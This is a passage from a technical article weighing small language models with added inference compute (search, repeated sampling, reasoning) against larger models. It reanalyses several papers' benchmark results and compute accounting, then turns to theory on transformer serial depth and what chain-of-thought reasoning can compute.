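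For the comparison with pretraining, the researchers tested the small model against one with about 14 times as many parameters, which gave one greedy answer to each question. They repeated the comparison for light, moderate and heavy use, measured by R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. The table shows how far the small model's accuracy was above or below the large model's, as a percentage of the large model's accuracy.

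| Questions and level of use | Small model with revisions | Small model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, light use | +21.6% | +19.1% |
| Medium questions, moderate use | +3.5% | −35.6% |
| Hard questions, heavy use | −37.2% | −52.9% |

The small model won six of the nine combinations of difficulty and use with revisions, but with search it won three and tied one. The common summary that small models win on easy and medium questions therefore overstates how well they do with search.

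Snell and colleagues concluded that training compute and inference compute can't be exchanged one for one. Extra inference compute could replace additional pretraining on questions within the small model's abilities, or when the model would get little use. On the hardest questions, or with heavy use, they judged that more pretraining was likely to be the better use of compute.

The 2025 version uses R values of 0.08, 0.40 and 11, half those in the 2024 preprint, because it doubles the inference compute per token to account for the verifier. The small model's allowance stays the same. But the formula also doubles the large model's inference compute, although a single greedy answer needs no verifier. If the large model's inference compute covers only its own answer, the small model's allowance falls from about 16 to about 9 under heavy use and hardly changes under light use. The published comparison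 therefore favours the small model too much under heavy use, where it already does worst.

The result is also limited because it rests on one model family and one benchmark, with only 100 questions in each difficulty group. For this comparison, the researchers used the known answers to sort the questions by difficulty, which nobody could do with a new problem. In their search experiments, sorting based on the verifier's scores worked nearly as well on small compute budgets but lost some of the benefit on large ones. The larger model had no more training data than the small one and received no extra inference compute, though a second attempt might have helped it too.

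### Can 1 billion parameters beat 405 billion?

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported far more extreme results with openly available models. Snell and colleagues cite it as an independent reproduction of their main finding. The small models used best-of-N, beam search or a more varied form of beam search, usually with up to 256 attempts, and a process reward model guided the choice. The large models each wrote a single chain of thought. The tests were MATH-500 and AIME24, which comes from a harder American competition.

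| Model | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, 512 attempts | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, with search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, with search | 76.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion, with search | 91.6 | 63.3 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion, with search | 95.2 | 83.3 |
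| o1 | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 79.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the 7-billion-parameter model beats OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both tests, but in the paper's results DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on MATH-500. The 1-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model only on MATH-500, and scored less than half as much on AIME24. The o1 models and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before answering, so the comparisons with them do not involve a large model that answers at once.

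Several of the leads are small. The 1-billion-parameter model leads by four problems out of 500 on MATH-500, where each of the two scores has a standard error of about two percentage points, or ten problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME24, the 3-billion-parameter Llama solved nine and the 405-billion-parameter Llama solved seven. The 7-billion-parameter model's lead over o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is about one problem. The 3-billion-parameter model's 21-problem lead on MATH-500 is the strongest evidence here that a small model can outscore the large Llama.

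The size of the verifier matters as well. Liu and colleagues tried verifiers with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, but they do not say which one produced the scores in the table. They report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 88.0 on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0 with a 72-billion-parameter one. Their list of the best results for each model gives 91.0 for that model and 76.4 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen, the same score as in the table. The half-billion-parameter model may therefore have used a verifier 144 times its size when it beat GPT-4o.

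Some verifiers also did poorly at scoring answers from models other than the ones that had produced their training data. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, search guided by several of these verifiers did worse than a simple majority vote. In one example, a verifier gave high scores to short responses and led the search to a wrong answer, while another led it to the right answer using nearly three times as many tokens.

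Liu and colleagues claim that their method reduces total FLOPs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their figures give a factor of 225 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama against the 405-billion-parameter one, and 79 for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model against DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of the compute in these totals is for training, which is more than 100,000 times the inference compute, because the totals include each model's full training but only the inference for a single test. On inference alone, the small Llama used about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the large one 4.3 × 10¹⁷, so the small model used about 28% less.

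Even that saving probably disappears once the verifier's compute is counted. The small Llama's figure matches the compute needed to generate 256 attempts of 400 tokens at each of 500 problems, at 2N FLOPs per token, so it seems to include nothing for checking them. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that read every token once would bring the total to about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, more than twice the large model's. With a 72-billion-parameter verifier, the total would be about 18 times the large model's. The small system could still use less compute over its lifetime, because it takes so much less to train. With the smaller verifier, and leaving out the compute that trained it, the small system's lifetime total would stay lower for about 30 billion problems.

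The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 contains a larger error. Liu and colleagues calculated its compute from all 671 billion of its parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion for each token. Correcting this reduces its training compute from 6.0 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the claimed saving from a factor of 79 to about 4. It also reduces DeepSeek-R1's inference compute to 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The small model used more than that, 8.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, even before any checking. The small model was also trained on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 generated.

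That training accounts for much of the small model's strength. With a single chain of thought and no search, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.4 on MATH-500 and 63.3 on AIME24, a harder test. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, with search and a 72-billion-parameter verifier, scored 91.0 on MATH-500 but only 36.7 on AIME24.

### Does the advantage extend beyond mathematics?

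Programming suits this comparison because tests can check answers automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues raised the share of faults that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43 per cent.

With the same supporting software, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more faults for less money than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DeepSeek model fixed 29.62 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total, compared with 24.00 per cent for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70 per cent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures use the companies' 2024 prices, so they show which option was cheaper for a customer but do not directly measure compute or model size.

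All the SWE-bench Lite results depend on having a suitable test that works, which a developer with a newly reported fault may not have yet. Brown and colleagues also found that for 11.3 per cent of the problems, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same solution. This favours repeated sampling, since with enough tries a faulty solution may pass by luck. When they removed these problems, the results were similar. For 35 of the 122 programming contest problems they could check, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct.

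The contests are also the clearest case in which the larger model did better even though answers were checked automatically. Each attempt by the 8-billion-parameter Llama used much less compute, but its chance of success was evidently lower by an even larger factor. A good checker is therefore not enough to give the small model the advantage.

Snell and colleagues write that it is unclear how far their findings extend beyond mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to verify, and that in some areas inference compute may have limits that pretraining does not. Liu and colleagues, who also tested only mathematics, name coding and chemistry as areas for further work. Essays, advice and strategic decisions are harder cases, because there may be no single correct answer for repeated attempts to agree on or for a program to check.

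### The conditions for a small model to win

The most favourable case for a small model is one in which a perfect checker costs nothing. Let the small model succeed with probability p on each attempt at a given problem, and the large model with probability q on its only attempt. If equal compute allows the small model k independent attempts, it has the better chance when

1 − (1 − p)^k > q, or equivalently p > 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k).

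The table applies this to the three allowances in the comparison by Snell and colleagues, giving the success rate per attempt that the small model must exceed if all attempts are equally long.

| Large model's success rate | 16 attempts (heavy use) | 63 attempts (moderate use) | 258 attempts (light use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0.89% |

These thresholds are low, which explains how such weak models can win on problems with automatic checks. They rise if the large model may try more than once, or if checking takes compute, because the small model can then make fewer attempts.

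Without a reliable checker, more attempts may not help. Majority voting picks the correct answer only if the model gives it more often than any single wrong answer, however many attempts it makes. Weighting the votes by a verifier's scores relaxes this requirement only as far as the verifier can tell good solutions from bad ones.

So the small model does better when it already solves the problem reasonably often, its correct answers can be identified with little compute, the large model gets only one attempt, and the models are used so lightly that the compute saved in training the small one covers its many attempts. The first condition is the most important. If the small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving the problem in 258 attempts, even with a perfect checker. A large model that succeeds once in 30 attempts is still the better choice.

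## What happens when the large model reasons too?

In most of the comparisons so far, the small model had extra inference compute and the large model answered without reasoning first, so the two differed in both parameter count and amount of reasoning. A win for the small model shows that reasoning can outweigh a difference in size, but not how well the large model would do if it reasoned too. This matters in practice because, as Wei et al. (2026) write in *Exstill*, every frontier model now reasons.

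Separating the effect of model size from the effect of reasoning requires testing a small and a large model, each with immediate answers and with reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports all four scores for closely matched models. These are the average scores on mathematics problems where the model had to write its own answer.

| | Immediate answers | Reasoning |
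|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 53.6 | 74.7 |

When both models reason, the larger one, which is nearly five times the size of the other, leads by 19 points. The small model scores higher, 55.4 to 53.6, when only it reasons, but that comparison alone understates the effect of size.

The four scores also show whether reasoning helps the larger model more or less than the smaller one:

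(74.7 − 53.6) − (55.4 − 39.9) = 21.1 − 15.5 = 5.6.

A positive result means that size and reasoning each add more when the other is present, while a negative result means that they partly substitute for each other, because reasoning provides some of the same gains as extra parameters. A small model that reasons can beat a large model that answers immediately in either case, so that win alone doesn't show whether the result is positive or negative.

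### Training on the same prompts with and without reasoning

Released models differ in many ways besides size and reasoning, so Boizard and colleagues trained their own. Their teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. They ran it on the same prompts in both modes, then trained one set of student models on the immediate answers and another on the reasoning outputs. Both sets started from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models at five sizes. The main training set had 1.3 million prompts on general subjects.

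The teacher's "immediate" answers could still show a few steps. For one calculus problem, its immediate answer was 1,417 characters long and its reasoning output was 11,225. Three other language models graded only the students' final answers, not the reasoning, by majority vote.

Each entry in the table gives the score with immediate answers, then the score with reasoning.

| Task | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
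|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 24.9 / 41.3 | 37.0 / 60.5 | 52.2 / 64.7 | 56.4 / 70.4 | 66.1 / 74.2 |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 / 43.5 | 65.2 / 65.0 | 72.0 / 75.6 | 79.1 / 84.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 / 22.4 | 24.1 / 43.7 | 39.9 / 55.4 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 53.6 / 74.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 / 29.9 | 41.2 / 56.1 | 60.3 / 70.9 | 63.9 / 85.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 |

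In 18 of the 20 pairs of equal-sized models, the one that reasoned scored higher. The two exceptions involved the smallest models on general multiple-choice questions.

Training on reasoning worked less well when the training set consisted of 300,000 mathematics problems. It still helped on mathematics from 1.5 billion parameters upward, but it made the small models worse at everything else. On general open-ended tasks, the half-billion-parameter student scored 31.8 after training on immediate answers and 8.2 after training on reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 1.6 points lower with reasoning. A student apparently must be large enough to learn to reason from one subject without losing ability in others.

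### Equal compute instead of equal size

These comparisons at equal size give reasoning an advantage, because the reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times as long as the immediate ones and took correspondingly more compute to train on. Boizard and colleagues found that it was usually better to use that compute to train a larger model on immediate answers.

On general multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter immediate-answer model slightly outscored the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model (79.1 against 75.6) with a fifth of the training compute. The 3-billion-parameter immediate-answer model scored 72.0, so adding reasoning gained 3.6 points and moving to the larger model gained 7.1. The gap in training compute was smaller on open-ended mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter immediate-answer model roughly matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much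 compute to train.

The main exceptions were open-ended tasks. To check that the format mattered and not the subject, the researchers tested law, programming and physics with one open-ended and one multiple-choice benchmark each. On summarising code, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model matched an immediate-answer model while using the same inference compute and only 1.3 times the training compute. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model needed ten times the inference compute of a 7-billion-parameter immediate-answer model with a similar score. A likely reason is that open-ended answers are fairly long even without reasoning. Reasoning made outputs about 7 times longer on open-ended tasks, but 10 to 15 times longer on multiple-choice ones.

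The gap at equal training compute also narrowed as the models grew, partly because small models waste more tokens on problems they fail. At half a billion parameters, wrong answers contained about twice as much reasoning as correct ones. At 14 billion the ratio was 1.5, and there were fewer wrong answers. On open-ended tasks, reasoning models with 7 billion parameters or more reached the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on accuracy for the same compute or less.

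How widely these results apply depends on what the training compute includes. Boizard and colleagues count only the fine-tuning, the further training they gave to models that Alibaba had already pretrained. If the reasoning outputs averaged 2,000 tokens, training the 3-billion-parameter student on all 1.3 million of them would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If Alibaba had pretrained both models on 1.4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed an extra 3.4 × 10²² FLOPs of pretraining, about 700 times the compute for the student's fine-tuning. Adding the compute the teacher used to write the outputs, which the researchers leave out, would hardly change this comparison. So the fivefold saving applies to someone who downloads a free pretrained model. A developer who has to pretrain the model first would need less compute to produce the small reasoning model than the larger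 model.

The evidence is also weaker at the top of the range. Three reasoning students scored above 53.6 on open-ended mathematics, but no immediate-answer student did. The only immediate-answer comparison for those three is a fitted curve extrapolated beyond 14 billion parameters. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent. It states that no reasoning model matches an immediate-answer model of equal training compute at any size tested, but later that reasoning models reach the frontier for training compute from 7 billion parameters. The result looks solid for small models and multiple-choice questions, but unsettled for larger models on open-ended questions. The researchers reproduced their main findings with a second teacher and Google's Gemma 3 models, but only up to 12 billion parameters. They tested only distillation, so reinforcement learning might give different results.

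A developer can use reasoning outputs for only some of a student's training examples. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on immediate answers first and used reasoning outputs for only the last quarter of the examples, the students kept most of the gain in accuracy on open-ended mathematics. When the researchers shuffled the two kinds together, with reasoning in no more than half the examples, the students improved at mathematics and still wrote short answers.

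### Which open models give the most accuracy for their compute?

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 existing open models on five benchmarks in mathematics and science, taking one answer per question. It plotted accuracy against estimated inference FLOPs, including those used for attention.

Mixture-of-experts models led the frontier, most clearly on the harder tests. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, and some small ones, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, also reached the frontier by reasoning at great length. On each benchmark, accuracy rose steeply with compute and then levelled off, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones. In 97 per cent of the models, wrong answers used more compute than correct ones, a pattern also seen in the students above.

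The list includes two Qwen3 models that Alibaba released in separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, which gives another set of four scores. AIME25 comes from the 2025 edition of the same American competition as AIME24. HMMT is a harder student competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME25 | HMMT | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, non-reasoning | 50.0 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
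| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 76.7 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, non-reasoning | 53.3 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 83.3 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

The small reasoning model beats the larger non-reasoning model on both competitions and ties with it on the science questions, but the larger reasoning model scores best on all three. Reasoning raised the larger model's score more than the small model's on the two competitions, and less on the science questions. I would put little weight on the direction of any of these differences.

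Each competition has only 30 problems, and the larger model's gain on AIME25 was only one problem greater than the small model's. In Alibaba's own published scores, the small model gained more, 33.9 points compared with 23.7 for the larger one. The non-reasoning versions also wrote out some working, because Prucs and colleagues asked every model for a chain of thought.

The larger model's lead when both models reason is more informative. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters, so, leaving attention aside, it does less arithmetic per token than the 4-billion-parameter model. Its stored parameters seem to help even though most of them are unused for any given token, which would explain why mixture-of-experts models do so well on a plot of accuracy against FLOPs. The plot leaves out the memory needed to store all the parameters.

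Prucs and colleagues also conclude that small models can match those with 30 billion parameters or more by reasoning longer, while using less compute. Their published list offers little support for this among dense models. The largest dense model on the list, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, has no reasoning mode. It scored 26.7 on AIME25 and the small Qwen3 reasoning model scored 76.7, but this comparison again changes both size and reasoning.

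### Should memory go to parameters or to reasoning?

For someone running a model on their own hardware, memory may be a tighter limit than time. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of memory between a model's parameters and its KV cache, which grows with every token of reasoning. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and stored each parameter in 4, 8 or 16 bits. To control the length of reasoning, they added the word "Wait" when a model would have stopped early and prompted it for a final answer when it reached its limit, which ranged from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens.

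Below about 4.2 gigabytes of parameters, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, a larger or more precisely stored model was a better use of memory than longer reasoning. Above that size, longer reasoning was the better use until accuracy stopped rising.

Two of their examples on AIME25 show the trade-off below the threshold. With about 2.6 gigabytes of memory, a 1.7-billion-parameter model using 6,000 tokens beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model using 18,000. With about 3.9 gigabytes, a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits using 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits using 18,000. The larger models were also faster because they generated fewer tokens.

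As with memory traffic, the reason is that the cache grows more slowly than the parameters as models get larger. At 8 bits, the smallest model's parameters take 0.71 gigabytes, and 30,000 tokens of reasoning add 3.2 gigabytes, more than four times as much. The 32-billion-parameter model's parameters take 32.7 gigabytes, and the same amount of reasoning adds 7.3 gigabytes, less than a quarter as much.

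This result is about memory and doesn't carry over to FLOPs, because storing a parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory without reducing the arithmetic. The threshold also applies when the model handles one problem at a time, and would move if many users shared the same parameters. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other model families, but they expect the threshold to shift as models improve.

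Sadhukhan and colleagues varied the reasoning length of the same Qwen3 family and measured compute. When they counted only FLOPs, every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was best over a meaningful range of budgets. When they added memory traffic, the smallest model was best only where accuracy was negligible. Extra compute was then better used on a larger model than on longer reasoning, until the model reached about 14 billion parameters, or 7 billion in a family distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

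### Do size and reasoning substitute for each other?

Several studies found that reasoning helps small models most. Reasoning can be turned on or off in Qwen3 models of every size. For the 235-billion-parameter model, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports scores on GPQA-Diamond of 62.9 without reasoning and 71.1 with it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Wei et al. cite scores on graduate-level science of 41.7 without reasoning and 55.9 with it. Reasoning therefore added 14.2 points to the small model and 8.2 to the large one, although the small model had learned both modes from larger Qwen3 models. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports a wider difference on choosing the right software tool for a request. Reasoning raised the score of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 22.9 to 57.7 per cent and that of a 4-billion-parameter one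 from 74.6 to 86.7 per cent.

*PointerBench* (2026) tests whether a model can find the right spot on a computer screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.6 per cent with reasoning off and 70.8 on the low reasoning setting, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 67.5 to 77.3. Luna with a little reasoning beat Sol without any. *PointerBench* doesn't report either model's size, so the stronger model may not be the larger one.

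Other studies found the opposite. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested five model families on sorting astronomical alerts into five classes, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-4B clearly worse and barely changed the performance of the 35-billion-parameter version. Among the models that benefited, the stronger ones gained more. On text classification, *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that a long chain of thought raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 80.44 to 80.70, while the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, rose from 78.61 to 83.95.

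Part of the disagreement comes from measuring gains in percentage points. A model that scores 75 per cent can gain at most 25 points, while one that scores 23 per cent can gain up to 77. In the tool-choice test, reasoning removed 45 per cent of the smaller model's errors and 48 per cent of the larger one's, so by this measure reasoning no longer appears to substitute for size. On GPQA-Diamond, it removed 24 per cent of the smaller model's errors and 22 per cent of the larger one's. Reasoning still helped Luna more than Sol, removing 40 per cent of Luna's errors and 30 per cent of Sol's.

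The difficulty of the task for the model probably explains much of the rest. Boizard and colleagues found that the gain from reasoning on general open-ended tasks was largest at 1.5 billion parameters (23.5 points) and fell to 8.1 points at 14 billion. On open-ended mathematics, where scores were lower, the gain rose from 4.7 points at half a billion parameters to about 21 at 7 and 14 billion. Reasoning may help little when a model is too small to reason well or large enough to know the answer already. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports the second possibility. It reports that on general-knowledge questions, the final answer could be read from larger models' internal signals earlier in the reasoning than from smaller models'.

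*Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) found a similar dependence on difficulty. It trained models on reasoning but had them answer without writing out their reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, they came within one or two per cent of full reasoning on the easier mathematics tests. On competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model fell far short of full reasoning, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

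Size can also improve the reasoning itself. Zhao suggests that a larger model may produce more varied attempts, more useful intermediate steps and more accurate judgements of its own work. If so, each token of reasoning helps a large model more than a small one, at least on problems that the large model can't already solve without reasoning.

Reasoning can make even a large model less accurate if the limit on its output is too low. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the simple problems of GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens on its total output, the model got 98.3 per cent right when it answered immediately and 60.0 per cent when it reasoned. The two modes were equally accurate only at 2,048 tokens. Asking a model to reason for longer also does not guarantee that it will. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked two Qwen3 models for various lengths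 of reasoning, but neither the length nor the accuracy followed the request. A request for 256 tokens, for example, produced 433. A flat accuracy curve from such an experiment is weak evidence about the value of longer reasoning, because the models hardly changed how long they reasoned.

On present evidence, size and reasoning can substitute for each other when the target score is within a small model's reach. On harder tasks, they more often strengthen each other, until the larger model's score approaches the maximum. In every comparison here that includes scores for both models with and without reasoning, the larger or stronger model had the highest score when it reasoned too. A small reasoning model's win over a large one that answers at once therefore doesn't show that size has stopped mattering.

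## What can longer reasoning supply, and what must be in the model already?

Whether longer reasoning can substitute for a larger model depends on why a model fails. The model may have all the knowledge it needs but too few steps to combine it, and written reasoning supplies those steps. Longer reasoning helps much less if the model lacks a fact or almost never finds the right approach.

### Layers, tokens and serial depth

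Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation processes each token separately. The developer chooses the number of layers before training, and every token passes through each layer once.

This limits the model's serial depth, the number of operations it can do in sequence, each depending on the result of the one before. Suppose someone lines up five different cups, rearranges them 200 times and asks for the final order. A person who writes down the order after each rearrangement only has to work out one at a time, but a model that answers at once has to work out all 200 within its stack of layers.

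A model can get around the limit by writing, because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer. At each layer, attention lets a later token use what the layers below produced for earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can return to the first only through a written token.

A small model can therefore do more work in sequence than a large one for the same compute. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) lists 28 layers for Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 64 for the 32-billion-parameter version. At 2N FLOPs per token, one token from the larger model takes as much compute as about four and a half from the smaller. Four tokens from the smaller model pass through 112 layers in sequence, compared with 64 for one token from the larger model. The larger model does more work in parallel within each layer.

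Layers are a crude unit because one layer contains many operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks the calculation into operations on at most two numbers and counts the longest chain of them. For example, adding four numbers takes a chain of two operations, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. The paper gives upper bounds on this count for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length. The last two columns of the table use those bounds to show what each model could do with the compute the largest model uses for one token.

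| Model | Serial depth of one token | Tokens for equal compute | Combined depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 27 | 121,230 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 6 | 37,236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 2 | 17,508 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 1 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 operations to the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones.

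In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure and found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has risen slowly over time in openly available models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both groups study depth because it limits how much reasoning a model can do that the people monitoring it cannot see.

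The combined depths in the table hold only if the small model makes good use of every token. But a token chosen from 131,072 possibilities conveys at most 17 bits, so a model needs several tokens to write out even a slightly complicated intermediate result.

### What can a transformer compute with and without written steps?

Several theorems make the limit precise for inputs that get longer while the number of layers stays the same. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that a transformer that answers without reasoning first can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The limit arises because transformers process all the tokens of a text in parallel, which also makes them quick to train.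 The paper argues that any other network that developers can train on a massive scale will probably have similar limits.

Under a standard assumption, even ordinary arithmetic falls outside this class. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered expressions made of numbers, brackets and the four basic operations, with arithmetic modulo a prime number so that only finitely many values can occur. They proved that a model with any fixed number of layers, and a width that grows as any fixed power of the input length, cannot directly evaluate some long expressions correctly. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems for which a circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

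Feng and colleagues then constructed a transformer that solves the problem by writing steps. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression, as in 2 × (3 + 4) = 2 × 7 = 14. The transformer needs only five layers, and its width does not have to grow as the expression gets longer. A similar construction with four layers solves systems of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. The researchers also extended the result to dynamic programming, a general method that splits a problem into smaller ones and reuses their answers.

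In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. They proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. The machine reads and writes one symbol at a time, and each token records what it changed. The transformer then uses attention to recover the machine's current state from these records. The table combines their results with those of two other papers, for an input of n tokens.

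| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, including the cup problem |
| Proportional to n² | At least whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
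| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), which tightened an earlier bound by Merrill and Sabharwal. The last row appears in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that allowing even slightly more steps makes new problems solvable.

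Extra parameters help much more when they add layers than when they only make existing layers wider. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that if the number of layers is fixed, the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input length to take the model beyond TC⁰. But a transformer can solve the one-way route problem if its number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

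*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a third construction, in which a transformer can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. At each step the model looks up a gate's two input values, calculates the gate's output and writes it down. This works only if the tokens hold results. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning did no better than one that answered at once.

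### Why a trained model may not find the steps

These constructions prove that suitable parameters exist, but the researchers chose them by hand, and a training run might never reach them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results on what transformers can do with written steps don't imply that transformers can learn to use those steps effectively. The limits on immediate answers are firmer, because they hold for every possible setting of the parameters.

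The constructions also depend on idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with text length, and their constructive proofs simplify attention and modify how signals are rescaled between layers. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but allow a different set of parameters for every input length, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all lengths.

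The limits also may not apply at the lengths people use. Rearrangements can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs again, so 200 rearrangements take only eight rounds. If one layer could do one round, a model with 28 layers would in principle have more than enough. Kurtulush calculated that a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu guarantees failure for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits.

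Experiments suggest that models have trouble well before any such limit. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the cup problem. The models solved it when they wrote out the steps, but without steps they were usually right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among five options. The researchers also gave a model the intermediate results as extra training targets, without letting it write them and read them back. This worked less well than a chain of thought on problems that are hard to do in parallel, so the extra information in the training data can't explain the whole benefit.

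Feng and colleagues got similar results with a million training examples per task. Three-layer models that learned from worked solutions were almost perfect on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming problems. Models with three to five layers that learned to answer directly mostly scored below 60 per cent. Models trained on arithmetic with up to 15 operations also did well on problems with 16 to 18. Accuracy stayed above 95 per cent even when 30 per cent of the training data had a missing step and a corrupted token.

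In both sets of experiments, the researchers wrote the chains of thought themselves and trained the models to reproduce them. This tests whether a model can learn a procedure from examples, which is easier than discovering one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) analyses parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It derives a much more favourable bound on learning the task with intermediate steps than without them. But few research problems have a procedure as obvious as the one for parity, which is to go through the string and keep a running result.

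A small model may have enough capacity to carry out a long calculation, but it must already have learned in training which steps are useful, how to do them reliably and when to use them.

### Facts that the parameters do not contain

A chain of thought depends only on the prompt, the parameters and the random choices made in sampling, so longer reasoning can't supply a fact about the world that neither the prompt nor training provided. If a model never learned when a minor treaty was signed, it will still have to guess the date, however long it reasons. Reasoning can help a model recall a date that it has stored but doesn't produce at once, or narrow down an unknown date from other events it knows about.

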